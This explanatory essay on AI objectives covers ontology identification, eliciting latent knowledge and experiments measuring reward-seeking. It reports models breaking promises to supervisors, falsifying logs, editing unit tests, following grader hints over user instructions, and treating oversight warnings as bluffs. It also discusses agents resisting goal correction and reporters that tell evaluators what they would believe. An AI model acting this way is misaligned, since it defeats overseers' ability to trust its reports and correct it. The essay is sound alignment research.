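Another method is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact about the world. The agent can't change this fact, so it gains only by making its evidence more informative. In the gridworld with the wrong settings, such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible if it trusted the user's corrections. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might ignore a correction it wrongly considered uninformative, or forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

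### Goals that the agent cannot check

An objective about the world may concern things the agent can't see while acting on them. Someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa will probably never see the person they save. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents with goals like this. In one example, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look, but this sets off chaotic movements that ruin the paperclips. To do well, it has to open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but keep it closed most of the time.

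An agent can't learn a goal that counts one state as good and another as bad if both produce exactly the same observations whatever the agent does. Kosoy therefore defines reward in terms of what the agent *could* observe, meaning the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Under this definition, there is always an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The agent needn't run it every time, and Kosoy proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning. Later work on *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also drops the assumption that an agent always observes its rewards.

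For the cleaning robot, the experiment might be to uncover the lens and look. Covering the lens wouldn't raise its reward, because the experiment would still reveal the dust. But if the robot permanently glued a picture of a clean floor over its only sensor, no later experiment would distinguish a dirty floor from a clean one, so by Kosoy's definition both states would get the same reward. Letting the reward also depend on the history would solve this, because the robot's history would include the gluing. But Kosoy notes that reward functions that depend on history can make any policy optimal, which was also Shah's objection to the coherence argument.

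The agent's own destruction causes a similar difficulty. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet to save someone, and be destroyed before it could observe whether the person survived. If the robot's observations after its destruction are the same either way, Kosoy's definition gives the same reward whether the person lives or dies, so the robot has no reason to care whether its sacrifice worked.

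Wyeth and Hutter face a related problem because some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions. One can interpret this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before.

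| Policy | Value if the end means death | Value if the end means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last column assumes the worst reward possible in this example, 1 per step. An agent that interprets the end as death prefers the safe action, and one that interprets it as ignorance prefers the risky one. A designer who wants an agent to care about the world after its last observation has to decide how the agent should value outcomes it will never observe.

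### The cost of caring about the world

An agent that wants accurate beliefs will protect its sensors, and may want more of them. Hibbard expects that model-based utility functions may motivate agents to observe their environment better. In the first example, a blinded agent would eventually gain almost 0.5 per step from a sensor that let it see again. This incentive would be useful in a robot if it led the robot to keep its lens clean. If the agent's goal depended on what people were doing, it would have a similar reason to watch them.

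A model-based objective can also give an agent reasons to change much more of the world than its sensors. A reward maximiser may seize resources to protect its reward, but it doesn't value distant clean floors for their own sake. A robot that wants as many clean floors as possible gains from every floor it can reach, and from the money and machines that would let it reach more. A mistake in its objective would affect all those places. With a narrower objective, such as keeping one room clean until morning, the robot would have much less to gain from expanding its reach, and designers can make a model-based objective as narrow as they like.

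Finally, an agent that foresees changes to its goal has a reason to resist them, as the agent that avoided the user did. This resistance is valuable if someone is trying to corrupt a good goal, but it makes a wrong goal hard to correct. Agents that ignore later changes don't resist correction, but they don't protect a good goal from accidents or thieves either. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that an agent plans for what it may learn about its goal but ignores the possibility that people will change how it learns. If the learning went wrong, people could then replace the learning process with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

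## How can an objective refer to things in a world model the AI has learned for itself?

If the cleaning robot's designers had written its world model themselves, giving it a model-based objective would be easy. They would know which variable stood for the dust on each patch of floor, and the objective could add those variables up. But a robot that learns its own model may spread the same information over thousands of unlabelled numbers, and its designers have to choose the objective before those numbers exist.

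Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to the thing a human goal is about. A model's ontology is the collection of things and states it contains. The problem doesn't arise for chess programs because the rules of chess define the pieces and what counts as a win.

### Descriptions that match the wrong thing

Hibbard suggested giving the agent a description of whatever matters, such as a text or a set of photographs. Once the agent has learned its model, it looks for a structure that fits. For example, its utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find something in its model that matches John Smith's name, address and photographs, and work out which variables represent his health. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists and doesn't describe one.

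In his tiny world with the variables *s*, *r* and *v*, the agent has to guess "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard assumes that this description will match exactly one variable. It does match only *r* if the agent sees *s* and *v*, but different sensors would change the result:

| What the agent observes | Variables that fit the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *v* | *r* | The intended match |
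| *s*, *r* and *v* | None | No match |
| Only *s* | *r* and *v* | Two matches |
| *s* and *r* | *v* | One match, but the wrong one |

Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing or several things. An agent that finds no match may fail, or it may keep learning until it finds one. The last case is worse because the agent would guess *v* and get the maximum score under its own objective, with no sign of an error.

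A more detailed description helps, but it can still fit several things in the robot's model. Suppose the designers describe dust with 1,000 photographs of floors, each labelled with the fraction that is dusty. The model may contain one variable for the dust on the floor, another for the dust in the image, and a third for the dust that a person looking at the image would report. All three match the labels on every photograph taken through a clean lens, but only an objective that refers to the first ranks cleaning the floor above covering the lens.

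Hibbard expects designers to be able to connect an objective to things in a learned model, because they know a lot about the physical world. He also points out that people learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to things in it, such as their mothers. So the problem has at least one solution, but designers would need to know how the brain does this before they could copy it.

### When the AI replaces its model

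A description that matches something in the AI's world model at first may stop matching when the model changes. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms as distinct objects, it can no longer calculate its utility.

This is an example of an "ontological crisis", a problem that de Blanc (2011) examined in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His method translates each state *j* of the new model into a set of probabilities, φ(*i* | *j*), that it corresponds to each state *i* of the old one. The utility of the new state is then

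*U*_new(*j*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *j*) · *U*_old(*i*)

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. It translates a state from one model into the other, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It adjusts the translations so that this prediction matches the first model's own as closely as possible, and does the same for predicted observations.

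The paper's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best translation that the program found in ten runs, along with a second goal for comparison:

| New location | Matching old location | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was the third location |
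|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would hope. If it had wanted the third location, which used to be next to the right-hand end, it would now prefer the fourth, which is next to that end now. Whether that is correct depends on why anyone wanted the agent at the third location, and neither model contains that information.

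The translation is also imperfect. If the agent moves left from location 5 in the new model, it will certainly arrive at location 4, but translating to the old model and back gives only a 71.5% probability of arriving there and a 28.3% probability of arriving at location 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. A more basic limitation is that it relies only on how states behave. If a genuine diamond and a perfect fake behaved identically in the new model, nothing in the model's structure would indicate which one the old goal referred to.

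### Fixing the form of the model in advance

Designers could try to avoid the problem by choosing the model's vocabulary themselves. The LessWrong essay *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* considers an induction program that must explain a series of observations. Its designers supply a simulator of quantum chemistry rather than letting the program invent its own laws of physics. The program searches only for a starting arrangement of particles and a rule for turning the simulated state into predicted observations. Since the designers wrote the simulator, they hope to find diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement.

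However, the program might find a starting arrangement in which the simulated particles form a computer that runs an entirely different model of the world. The rule would then read the computer's output. This could predict the observations better than simulating every particle on the planet, because the computer could ignore unimportant details. If the designers looked for diamonds among the simulated particles, they would find only parts of the computer.

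They could forbid simulated computers, but according to the essay, the program would probably then find another unintended solution, because few possible solutions use the simulator as intended. A restriction works reliably only if the model can't express any unintended solution. For example, some image-recognition networks apply the same operation at every position in an image, so they must treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Nobody knows how to impose a similar restriction that would make part of a network represent diamonds.

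### Values about things that may not exist

So far, the designers have known what they wanted the objective to refer to. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values make this difficult too. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the raw data from their eyes. They also want these things to be good in reality, not just to believe that they are. But these things are variables in people's own models of the world, and an AI's model may have no counterpart for them.

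Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world could satisfy the wish, and an AI with an accurate model would have no variable for the ghosts' happiness. An AI that used the person's model instead would have that variable but would make worse predictions.

An AI can't solve this problem by asking people which outcomes they prefer. Suppose it shows them pictures of possible futures, and some of those futures include a genocide in a distant country. People will rank a future low if its picture shows mass graves, but they won't notice a genocide that the picture leaves out. The AI may conclude that people mainly want to keep mass killings out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences themselves. For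 example, someone who lived before modern science could not sensibly rank plans for genetic engineering, because nothing in their model of the world corresponds to it.

Trees are a more hopeful case. Examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern and have a concept for it. A commenter on Wentworth's essay adds that people have long experience of discovering that something they valued isn't real. The commenter thinks an AI should learn how people would want to revise their concepts in such cases, rather than apply a general formula for matching one model to another.

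Some goals also depend on who has them. If Alice wants good food in her stomach, an AI that copied her goal word for word would want good food in its own stomach. To help her, it has to translate "my stomach" into "Alice's stomach". That is easy for food, but much harder for a goal such as living somewhere she finds beautiful, which depends on the details of her mind. Physicists can use relativity to translate positions and speeds between observers' points of view, but no comparable theory exists for translating goals.

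Many useful objectives avoid the worst of this. A cleaning robot only has to identify the dust on the floor, without understanding beauty or settling whether ghosts exist. The main risk is that it picks a close substitute, such as only the dust that people can see.

### Asking the model what it knows

Designers could train the AI to answer questions about what it knows, instead of searching its model for the right variable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people.

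Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. People would approve of the resulting video, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must contain the information that the camera would be facing a screen. Information that the model has but its ordinary output doesn't reveal is called "latent knowledge".

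The designers therefore add a "reporter", a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
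- The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the list of actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | Yes | "No" | "No" |
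| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training, so training gives no reason to expect the direct translator. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training even favours the human simulator. For example, if they label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. An AI that chose its plans by the human simulator's answers would still have the same incentive to fool the camera.

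### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues first try to collect better data. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the video with what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give a wrong answer and be penalised in training.

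But training could then produce a reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all 100. This reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. Other AI systems could teach people the missing physics, but explaining something may take far more computation than training a network to predict it. People could also adopt whatever model predicts the videos best, but in the worst case that model contains nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they would still have to solve ontology identification.

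Another approach is to change the training so that it penalises features the human simulator is likely to have:

| What the training penalises | Why this might help | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Imitating people requires a model of everything they believe, while translating requires only a few concepts | If the predictor's model is huge, translating from it may be the more complicated task |
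| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating a person may be quick for all the questions in the training data |
| Waiting for the predicted video | The predictor may establish that a theft will happen before it works out what the camera will show | It may be clear that people won't notice a theft before it is clear whether there will be one |
| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | It could check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

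Christiano and colleagues count a proposal as a failure if they can describe one plausible case in which it wouldn't work. Their counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but some might still work in practice.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, describes a later proposal that rewards a reporter for giving different answers about two paired worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. The videos are identical, so the human simulator must give the same answer for both and would be penalised. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds, such as the hacked camera's power consumption.

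Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that the basic difficulty is general. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the system's own best guess. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator would consider correct. They prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible under the conditions they were designed for:

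- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as it doesn't favour one top-scoring system over another.

For example, an engineer might label short programs as correct or faulty and get every label right because the faults are easy to see. A system that reports whether a program works will then match the labels just as well as one that reports what the engineer would say. The two systems will give different answers only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues say that this also applies to predictors without goals, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

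The second result shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely this is. Training could still favour honest systems for some reason other than their score, or developers could avoid the problem by using evidence from inside the network. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption, it may not be clear what an honest answer is.

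### Reading knowledge from inside the network

Researchers have made some progress by examining networks' internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier work in which linear probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. But each question needs a separate probe, trained on labelled examples.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They used about a million training examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and tasks that involved predicting the surrounding text. They then tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and others secretly followed an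 encoded instruction.

| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method using the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| A word the model never says | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

On two of three tests of this kind, the oracles also matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs. On the third, getting the model to complete a sentence such as "The secret is…" worked better than reading its activations.

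In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the method, mainly by using better training questions. The score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing would score 0. The oracles still often make things up, but asking the same question several times helps to detect this. On the secret-word task, they were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 19.4% of the questions still had an answer, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

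This would be useful for an audit, where a few reliable discoveries may be enough. But a planner's objective needs an answer about every plan, and the planner may seek out plans on which the oracle is wrong. Agreement between attempts doesn't protect against a human simulator either, because an oracle that always reported what people would believe would also give consistent answers.

Bauer and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own tests. An oracle can sometimes reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that, without using anything else the model knows. They designed their questions to make this harder. But the secrets in these experiments are things that people already understand and can check, such as a word, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an oracle could explain a fact that no human knows.

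### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

An objective could more easily refer to things in an AI's world model if the AI learned human concepts on its own. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that it will, because some ways of summarising the world are useful to almost any learner. A tree contains an enormous number of atoms, but a few facts, such as its position and species, are enough to predict most of what matters about it from a distance. A learner that tracked only atoms would need far more computation to make the same predictions.

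*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues on this basis that people could learn to read an advanced AI's entire world model. The parts of the AI that make plans would have to look up facts about many different things, so the model would probably store those facts in a consistent format. Once researchers had worked out the format, they wouldn't need to decode each concept separately. They could then write an objective that refers to the right variable, or keep only the world model and train a new policy to use it.

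The essay concedes that language models don't yet look unified in this way. Researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then wrote about the tower as if it were there. But it didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome, although a model that kept all its facts about Rome together would be expected to. The essay suggests that models may become more unified as they become more capable, or that researchers may not have found the unified part yet.

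Another reason for language models to share human concepts is that they learn from human text. A model can't predict what people write about diamonds, theft and dirty floors without some representation of these things. Christiano and colleagues accept that such models may mostly use human concepts, but consider it just as possible that part of their reasoning is alien and has no short explanation. They worry less about an AI that describes the world in terms of strings or atoms than about messy models that fit no description people would recognise.

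A comment on the essay about the chemistry simulator suggests looking for shared concepts by searching for information that many successful theories about the world have in common, and ignoring whatever is specific to one of them. An AI may consider many theories, and its concept of a strawberry should survive when it revises its theory of quantum physics.

These are good reasons to expect that the thing people care about will be somewhere in the model. But the objective may still refer to a substitute, because the substitutes are natural concepts too. A model trained on human text has to represent what people believe as well as what is true, since people write about both. The better it understands people, the more accurately it can represent a substitute such as "a floor that people would call clean".

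### Learning the goal as well as the model

Designers may not have to write the objective, because the robot could learn it, just as it learns its world model. People would score many examples, and a neural network with parameters θ would learn a function, *u*_θ(*s*), that predicts the score from the world model's representation of a state.

A trained function has several advantages over an objective that people write by hand. Nobody has to know which numbers in the world model represent dust, because training finds them. People can retrain the function on new examples if the world model changes or the function makes mistakes. Neural networks are also good at concepts with fuzzy boundaries, and language models have a fair grasp of everyday morality. If the goal and the world model use the same kind of network, they might cope about equally well with new situations.

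A learned function may be the only option for complicated goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody could write human values as a mathematical utility function, because they come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations. It goes further and argues that no single function could combine them. This matters less for an AI with a limited job, which doesn't need a function covering everything people value.

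The learned function still depends on examples that people scored, so it can learn what looks good to them, just as the reporter can. A planner makes this worse because it tends to pick plans that the function scores too highly, as it does with errors in a world model. The function is most likely to be wrong about plans unlike any of the examples.

Suppose the function correctly gives cleaning a score of 0.95. The robot also considers strange plans that each deserve 0.60, but the function's scores for them have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A strange plan beats cleaning if the function overestimates it by more than 0.35, which happens for about one in 4,300 of them.

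| Strange plans considered | Chance that at least one beats cleaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 90% |

A function that is reliable enough to judge ordinary plans can therefore fail when a planner searches for its maximum. With errors half as large, a strange plan would win less than once in 100 billion attempts, so greater accuracy would help a lot if the errors really were random and independent.

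Defenders of learned goals also argue that a planner exploiting such errors would be less dangerous than an AI that competently pursued a wrong goal, because its plans would fit noise in the function and its behaviour would be incoherent. This is plausible if the errors are random. But if the function has learned to reward floors that look clean, its errors follow a pattern, which a planner can exploit competently, for example by covering the lens.

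One remedy is to have the function estimate its own uncertainty and lower the scores of plans it is unsure about. Another, called quantilisation, is to choose at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of plans instead of searching for the maximum. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest score, a maximiser will always choose it, while a quantiliser will choose it, on average, at most once in 1,000 attempts. The disadvantage is that a quantiliser will also hardly ever choose a brilliant plan that is just as rare.

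## Which kind of objective does training produce?

If a large language model acquires an objective, that objective is a by-product of training, because developers don't write one into the network or connect one to its world model. Researchers have made conflicting predictions about what the objective will be, and experiments from 2026 have begun to test them.

### Three predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nobody knows how to use training to make a system care about particular things in the world. In his view, training can at best aim a system at fairly shallow functions of sensor data, rewards and other scores that a program can calculate. A high score on such a function doesn't guarantee the intended outcome in the world. For example, no function of a webcam image can show that people outside the camera's view are safe.

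Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them pursue it, and he did not claim that training always makes a system want reward. He allowed that a system might come to care about something in its environment by accident, as humans partly did, but he claimed that developers can't choose what that thing will be.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued the same year that trained networks usually don't have reward as their goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to seize it, because computations about the button have never led to reward. It may even avoid the button,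 since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then leave more rubbish on the floor. Training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin.

Turner was writing mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms, for example, calculate the long-run reward available from every state and then choose the actions that lead to the most. Such an algorithm will eventually pursue a large, distant reward even if it has never done anything similar. Turner points out that the theorems behind this require the system to try everything, which real systems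 don't do.

In 2025 Turner dropped his assumption that a network would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become a main goal. Pretraining already teaches a language model about rewards and graders, so its reasoning can involve them from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a finished task.

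Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, question whether training produces a model that satisfies its training objective at all. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible function. Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a sample of situations, not on every situation in which it will be used. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters.

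Suppose that, on new data, the best possible system makes mistakes 2% of the time, the best network of a given size 3%, the network that best fits the training data 5%, and the network that training actually finds 6%. The total shortfall of 4 percentage points consists of 1 point of approximation error, 2 of estimation error and 1 of optimisation error. Optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early can improve performance on new data, although Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as never negative. A total of exactly zero is still very unlikely.

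A model that falls slightly short of the intended goal may still be pursuing it, just as a chess player who sometimes blunders is still trying to win. Estimation error matters more to the question of which goal a model has learned, because many different rules can fit the same training data. One image classifier learned to associate insects with foliage and failed when insects appeared against unusual backgrounds. A model may similarly learn a goal that matches the intended one only in situations like those in training.

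Suppose developers train the cleaning robot by scoring its camera images, and nothing covers the lens during training. On all three views, the robot may learn to clean. The views differ on what it will do later, when it can cover the lens and knows that the images determine its score.

| View | What the robot does when the grader and the developers favour different actions |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | It covers the lens if training has succeeded in aiming it at the score. Caring about the floor would be a lucky accident. |
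| Turner | It keeps cleaning, unless training has strengthened thoughts about the score itself. |
| Maier and colleagues | The training data don't settle the question, so it may follow the grader, the developers or neither. |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary training can't show which prediction is right, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Researchers could tell a model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else, but capable models often recognise this as a test. For example, GPT-5.5 noticed a conflict between what a grader rewarded and what a user wanted, concluded that this was a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. It may have been trying to serve the user or to please whoever had set the test.

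*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that earns high reward without representing a grader is not reward-seeking.

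The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, and a language model expanded each one into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained the model they were studying to predict these documents. After this training, the model can recall, for instance, that OpenAI's graders prefer double quotation marks, without any mention of this in its prompt. The documents describe what graders and people prefer but not how any AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

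Changing only a model's belief about what the grader likes does not show whether the model aims to please the grader or its users. If it learns that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them, it may have assumed that users like them too. In a similar case from early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style.

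The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing preferences and trained two copies. For one copy, the grader prefers a style *f* and the developer prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The result is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the developer prefers *f*)

If a model uses double quotes 70% of the time when the grader prefers them and 40% of the time when the developer prefers them, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows the developer's preference more often than the grader's, and 0 if neither preference affects its choice.

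Most of the tests used three choices of Python style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotes. The tests set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, the users of coding assistants, or an invented EU law. The researchers included the law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training did not fully overcome this. The documents about one party may also be more convincing than those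 about another. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in any single version.

### The o3 experiments

The main experiments used checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training. They came from the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make its reasoning model o3 more capable. None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025.

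For the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 versions of each of four checkpoints and ran them on 14 sets of tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less consistent on some others.

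The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. It can break the promise or admit that it failed. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
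|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also compare odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. For the late checkpoint, a rate of 87% means odds of 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7, and 9% means odds of 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.099, so the change of belief multiplied its odds of breaking its promise by about 68. The same change multiplied the early checkpoint's odds by about 2.

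The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. It mostly stopped when it came to believe the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also said the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

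In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest report would fail them. It then made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training had rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average gap for one style choice on short programming tasks:

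| Model | Gap before this training | Gap after this training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have become more responsive to graders in general. These results fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

Later checkpoints might have larger gaps because they learn the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall more. The researchers found both explanations inadequate, and the fairly flat results for the other parts also count against them.

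The model may simply recall the grader's preference more easily in a coding task, and this explanation is harder to rule out. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double quotes, so it was not knowingly choosing the grader over the leadership. The run with the promise is better evidence, because the model recalled what both wanted. The researchers picked both runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often either behaviour occurs.

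The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. Still, the gap on the promise task is very large. The early checkpoint behaved roughly as Turner's original argument suggests, since its beliefs about the grader made only a modest difference. The late checkpoint did not behave this way, although his 2025 revision explains how training could have strengthened a concept of grading the model already had. Maier and colleagues' argument is consistent with both checkpoints, but it gives no reason to expect a drift towards the grader in particular.

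### A hint about the reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, includes a much simpler example of the conflict than a broken promise. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata shows that a grader rewards even numbers, and a late checkpoint returns 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (March 2026) uses a task of this kind to compare how often different checkpoints follow the hint about reward instead of the direct instruction. The late o3 checkpoint did this more often than the early one or the released o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instruction.

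The model did not follow a hint just because it was conspicuous. It ignored the hint when the researchers labelled the number a "cost" or a "loss", where lower is better. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". By the end, it could decode, by reasoning alone, a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and it followed that hint too.

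Warnings helped only partly. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the researchers didn't want it, or that an audit would almost certainly catch it. Another version of the prompt said that a human would read the model's reasoning if it disobeyed. The model sometimes decided this was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

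The released o3's lower rates probably reflect its safety training. That training might have weakened the pursuit of reward, or it might have taught the model when to hide it. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released model on several tests, counting how often each reasoned about graders or oversight from outside the story it had been given:

| Test | Such reasoning, late checkpoint | Such reasoning, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
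|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Safety training changed how the model behaved when it could falsify logs, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers train against a reward-seeker's misbehaviour, the model may learn only what they reward in that situation and go on seeking reward elsewhere.

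### Is reward the goal or a means to it?

A model might pursue reward for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might do so to protect some other goal, for example because a low score could lead developers to change it, which is called instrumental reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model try to please the grader. They would behave differently once no grader could affect them. An instrumental reward-seeker would then be free to pursue its other goal, so many researchers consider it more dangerous.

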